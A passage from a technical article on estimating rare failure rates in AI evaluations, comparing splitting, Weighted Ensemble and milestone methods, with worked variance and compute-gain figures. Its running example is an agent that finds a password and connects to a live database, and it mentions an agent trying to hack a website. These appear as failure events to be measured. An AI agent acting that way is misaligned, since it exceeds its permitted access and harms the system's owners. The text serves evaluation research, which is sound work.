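which is 32% for 20 repetitions. A measured gain of 1.5 then has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.6, so branching may have saved a lot of compute or wasted some. It takes about 60 repetitions before the interval for a gain of 1.5 lies entirely above 1. Large gains are much easier to establish. With 20 repetitions, the interval for a gain of 110 runs from about 50 to 190.

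These intervals are somewhat too narrow for splitting. Each estimate is a product of several fractions, so its distribution has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. For the database agent with 180 runs per stage, the relative error of $s^2$ is about 47%, compared with 32% under a normal distribution.

The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate many times on random selections from the data, can give intervals without assuming a bell curve. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put intervals around rare-event probabilities for a small story-writing model. In splitting, the evaluator has to resample whole repetitions, because resampling single branches would treat related branches as independent. A route to failure that occurred in none of the repetitions will also be missing from every resample.

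### What levels that predict failure poorly cost

With 3,600 runs per stage, the branches in the database agent's last stage start from about 360 saved states, ten from each. If all these states are equally likely to lead to failure, the branches are equivalent to 3,600 independent trials. If instead 1 in 10 states is certain to fail and the rest are certain not to, all ten branches from a state end the same way, so the 3,600 branches give only as much information as about 360 independent trials. The last stage then contributes 9/360 to the relative variance instead of 9/3,600, which raises the total from 0.01 to 0.0325 and reduces the gain from about 118 to 36.

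About 360 of the 3,600 branches fail in both cases, so the passing counts look the same. An evaluator who treated the branches as independent runs would report a relative error of 10% instead of the true 18%, and would claim more than three times the real gain.

Most real levels will lie somewhere in between. Let $b$ again be the share of the variance that lies between saved states, this time for the outcome of the last stage. With $R$ branches per state, the stage's contribution to the relative variance grows by a factor of $1+(R-1)b$. The evaluator can estimate $b$ from how often siblings agree:

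| Variance between saved states | Siblings of a failed branch that also fail | Relative standard error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 118 |
| 10% | 19% | 11% | 96 |
| 50% | 55% | 15% | 56 |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 36 |

The loss is larger when a run's outcome is determined earlier. If every run's outcome were already determined by the time it found the password at level 1, later branching would add no information beyond the 3,600 starting runs. The procedure would be as precise as 3,600 naive runs but use 2.35 times as much compute, for a gain of 0.43.

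Three signs point to levels like these, and the first to appear is that the failures have few distinct ancestors. In the example, the failures descend from about 140 starting runs if the saved states are equally dangerous, but from only about 33 if the last stage is already decided.

The other two signs, many estimates of zero and an occasional very large one, have a common cause. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is doomed from its first step, and no level helps to find it. A repetition with 180 starting runs has a 1.8% chance of including a doomed run. If it does, the estimate is about 1/180, which is 56 times too high. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 70% chance that all 20 repetitions return zero.

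Estimates of zero at least make the evaluator suspicious. It is worse if half of the failures come gradually through the levels and half come from doomed runs. Then there is an 84% chance that 20 repetitions all miss the doomed runs. If they do, the estimates would agree well at about half the true rate, and the measured gain would be large.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

The experiments of Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, show how large the gap between theory and practice can be. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, keeps the number of partial texts constant instead of letting it depend on how many reach a level. Every text starts with the same weight. At each checkpoint the algorithm does the following:

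1. It sorts the partial texts into groups, called bins, according to some signal of progress.
2. It gives each occupied bin about the same number of places for the next stretch.
3. It fills a bin's places by drawing from the texts in that bin, with probability proportional to their weights. Texts in a sparsely filled bin get copied, and many of those in a crowded bin disappear.
4. It divides the bin's total weight equally among the texts that now occupy it.

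The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that show the behavior. For a large number $N$ of texts, its variance is approximately $\sigma^2/N$, where

$$\sigma^2=H_0+\sum_{k}\sum_{b}\frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\,H_{k,b}$$

Here $b$ labels a bin, $\pi_{k,b}$ is the probability that an ordinary text falls into that bin at checkpoint $k$, and $\alpha_{k,b}$ is the share of places the algorithm gives it. $H_{k,b}$ is the variance, across texts in the bin, of the probability of ending in the rare event, evaluated when the text reaches the next checkpoint. $H_0$ is the same quantity for the first stretch, before any sorting. $H_{k,b}$ is large when a bin mixes harmless texts with dangerous ones, as happens when the level predicts poorly. The gain in samples is $p(1-p)/\sigma^2$.

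The story-writing model in the main tests, TinyStories-33M, wrote 20 tokens per story, with checkpoints every 4 tokens, and a classifier decided which stories were toxic. Each repetition used 14,336 stories, and Liu and colleagues report 40 repetitions. For the prompt behind the gains quoted earlier, a reference run of about a million ordinary samples put the probability of a toxic story at $1.24\times10^{-5}$:

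| Signal used for sorting | Error of the mean estimate | Repetitions that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random bins) | 73% too high | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score of the partial story | 50% too high | 6% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activations, then the toxicity score | 4% too high | 3% | 2.16 |

Ideal splitting would give a far larger gain. Seven perfect levels, each passed with probability 0.2, correspond to almost the same failure probability. Their gain would be about 400 even if each run of a stage used as much compute as a complete story, and larger if the stages were shorter.

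Most of the gap comes from stories that are too closely related. With the best signal, 77% of the final stories in a repetition were toxic. Based on their weights alone, they were equivalent to about 750 equally weighted stories. If those 750 were independent, the relative error would be under 4%, but the actual spread between repetitions was about 160%. One repetition therefore provided as much information as 0.4 independent toxic stories, while the same number of ordinary samples would contain 0.18 toxic stories on average.

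Liu and colleagues trace a story from another prompt through the algorithm, and it shows why the signals predict so little. The story begins "stubborn donkey with a" and ends with a score above the toxicity threshold of 7. Its score was −1.2 after 4 tokens, −4.1 after 8, 0.7 after 12 and 6.3 after 16, so it looked more harmless halfway through than at the start.

In a test on that prompt, raising the number of bins from 4 to 12 lowered the error of the mean estimate from 36% to 10%, but with 16 bins the error was 91%. When every bin gets the same number of places, doubling the number of bins helps only if the bins become so much more uniform that the sum of $\pi^2H$ falls by more than half.

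The gain of 2.16 is uncertain. The reference probability is estimated from about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is 28%, and with 40 repetitions the variance has an error of at least 23%. (The number of repetitions may have been 34, because the published shares of zeros for this prompt are multiples of 1/34.) For comparison, *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generating examples of rare model behavior, uses only prompts and behaviors with at least 500 recorded occurrences, which keeps the error of the reference probability below 5%.

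The gain also varies widely with the choice of signal. Liu and colleagues tried 32 signals based on the model's internals on this prompt, and applying their formula to the published spreads gives gains from 0.006 to 23. The signal with the gain of 0.006 produced a mean estimate more than five times too high, apparently because one repetition was over a hundred times too high. The signal with the gain of 23 underestimated the probability by 71%. Neither gain is a good measure of efficiency, and someone who doesn't already know $p$ can't pick the signal whose estimate is closest to it.

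On another prompt, the toxicity score alone had a published gain of 23.6, although its mean estimate was 88% too low. This happens when the repetitions miss the rare large estimates that would have corrected the average. Missing them also makes the measured variance too small, which inflates the gain. Without the reference probability, an evaluator would have calculated a gain of 2.9 from the same repetitions and still been misled.

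These gains leave out the compute used to score partial stories, which can be large. With the best signal, the classifier reads each story about three times instead of once. If one reading took as much compute as writing the story, the gain would fall from 2.16 to about 1.1. In a second experiment, on harmful requests to two larger models, Liu and colleagues compared the elapsed time of Weighted Ensemble with that of two methods that first learn a biased sampler, but they gave no time for naive sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble took 90 minutes and the other two methods took 109 and 176.

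### Milestones for agents

Weighted Ensemble reached language models partly through a problem in agent evaluation. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed estimating how often an agent completes a hard, dangerous task by dividing the task into milestones and multiplying their success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* on ten tasks that involved a terminal, Python code and logic puzzles. They ran the agent 100 times from the start and 100 times per milestone. Each milestone attempt continued from a run that had passed the previous milestone, so the method is a form of fixed-effort splitting.

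The milestone estimate has been proved to have a lower variance than the naive one. But the proof compares $N$ runs per milestone with $N$ complete runs, so the milestone method may use more compute, and the result doesn't establish a gain above 1.

The milestone estimates were also biased. When success required submitting every intermediate answer in the right order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, this happened for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Agents were solving tasks by skipping milestones or reaching them in a different order. This is the same shortcut problem as in the example of the database agent's backup script, and it occurred even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a strict sequence of steps.

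Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that the agent never solved. At each step, an expert picks the best of several proposed actions, and the estimated success rate is multiplied by $1/(i(i+1))$ if the expert picks the $i$-th most likely one. Even when the expert always picks the first proposal, the factor is 1/2, so a ten-step task in which nearly every proposal would work gets an estimated success rate of about 1 in 1,000.

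An evaluator can repeat Højmark and colleagues' comparison with little compute by testing the splitting procedure on an event that isn't very rare. For the database agent, this could be connecting to the live database, which it does in 1 run in 100. About 2,000 complete runs would contain around 20 connections, enough to reveal a large bias from shortcuts or faulty restores.

Højmark and colleagues suggested Weighted Ensemble as a better method for agents, and Liu and colleagues have since applied it to single responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, a relative of splitting, to search over prompts instead of continuations. The levels are increasing degrees of severity, such as the length of a runaway response, and the method produces estimates with as few as 200 model calls. The estimated probability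 applies to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in real use. Dorman and colleagues cut a finished text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. Repeating this gradually moves the sample towards rare texts.

The papers that introduce these three methods don't test them on runs with tools, so their results don't account for restores, long tool calls or the extra compute that longer contexts require. One advantage of agent runs is that 40 steps may contain recognizable events, such as finding a password, that hint at where the run is heading, while a 20-token story gives few such clues. However, Xun and colleagues argue that most unwanted behaviors are all-or-nothing, with no intermediate signal for a method to follow. Their example is an agent that either tries to hack a website or does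 not.

### Where branching stops paying

For common failures, the ideal gain is so small that ordinary overheads can cancel it. Suppose a failure has probability $p=0.05$, and one intermediate level halfway through the run splits it into two equally hard stages. Each stage has a passing probability of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, and contributes 3.47 to the relative variance for one run per stage. Runs that miss the level continue to the end, so one run from each stage has an average combined cost of 1.39 full runs. The product of variance and cost is $6.94\times1.39=9.6$, compared with 19 for naive Monte Carlo, so the gain is about 2.0. If every branch has to replay its prefix at full cost, the gain falls to 1.45.

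The next table shows the same design for other failure rates. In the last column, the evaluator also has to replay the prefix, and 10% of the second-stage variance lies between saved states.

| Probability of failure | Ideal gain | With replay | With replay and a slightly worse level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
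| 0.0001 | 34 | 25 | 4.3 |

With full replay and an otherwise perfect level, branching breaks even with naive Monte Carlo at a failure rate of about 15%. At $p=0.05$, a judge model that increased the branching procedure's compute by a fifth would reduce the gain in the last column from 1.2 to 1.03. Without a judge, branching at that failure rate loses its advantage once the share of the second stage's variance that lies between saved states reaches 56% without replay, or 26% with replay.

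The harmful-request experiments of Liu and colleagues cover this range. They don't publish gains for these experiments, but their formula gives approximate values for Llama-3.1-8B if the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five repetitions. The gains of the best version are about 0.9 and 0.6 for two behaviors with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, and about 5 for one with a probability of 0.25%. Five repetitions leave an error of about 70% in each variance, so the individual values are unreliable, but they fit the expectation that it is hard to beat naive sampling with branching when a few percent of runs fail.

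The absolute saving is also small at $p=0.05$, where naive Monte Carlo needs 1,900 runs for a relative error of 10% and ideal branching saves about 940 of them. To get that saving, the evaluator would have to build snapshots, define a level and run a pilot. Even then, 20 repetitions couldn't confirm the saving, because the 95% interval for a gain of 2.0 extends slightly below 1. A hundred complete runs would contain about five failures, so the evaluator would see early on that naive Monte Carlo is good enough.

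### What to publish with a claimed gain

A gain is a ratio of two products, and readers can check it only if they have all four numbers and know how the evaluator obtained them. The publication should contain:

- The model version, sampling settings, tools and time limits, along with exact definitions of the failure and every level. It should say when the evaluator fixed them and which other designs the evaluator tried first.
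- The estimate and the compute of every repetition, including the repetitions that returned zero. A mean and standard deviation would hide the single huge estimate that dominates both.
- For each stage, the number of runs started and passed, the average cost, the number of distinct ancestors and how often siblings agreed.
- The average cost of a naive run with the same caching and the same sandbox, and the value of $p$ used for the naive variance, with the number of observed failures behind it if it comes from a separate reference run.
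- A separate total for each cost component in the earlier list, from tokens to judge calls, and one for the pilot. Xun and colleagues count every model inference that goes into building a sampler, but not calls to outside models that write candidate prompts, and they say openly that this understates the cost of some methods.
- The gain with a confidence interval, in tokens and in machine time, and the elapsed time of both methods.
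- The result of a comparison with naive Monte Carlo on a more common event.

The evaluator should also release the finished transcripts with their weights where this is safe. Readers who define the failure differently can add up the weights of the runs that meet their own definition, without running the agent again. Liu and colleagues prove that Weighted Ensemble estimates remain unbiased when the runs are reused this way. On one prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs had finished, which made toxic stories almost seven times as common. With their most reliable signal, the mean Weighted Ensemble estimate was off by 1.2%. Estimates from the two methods with a learned sampler were about 60% too low, because those samplers had concentrated on stories that met the original definition and rarely produced the ones that the new definition added.
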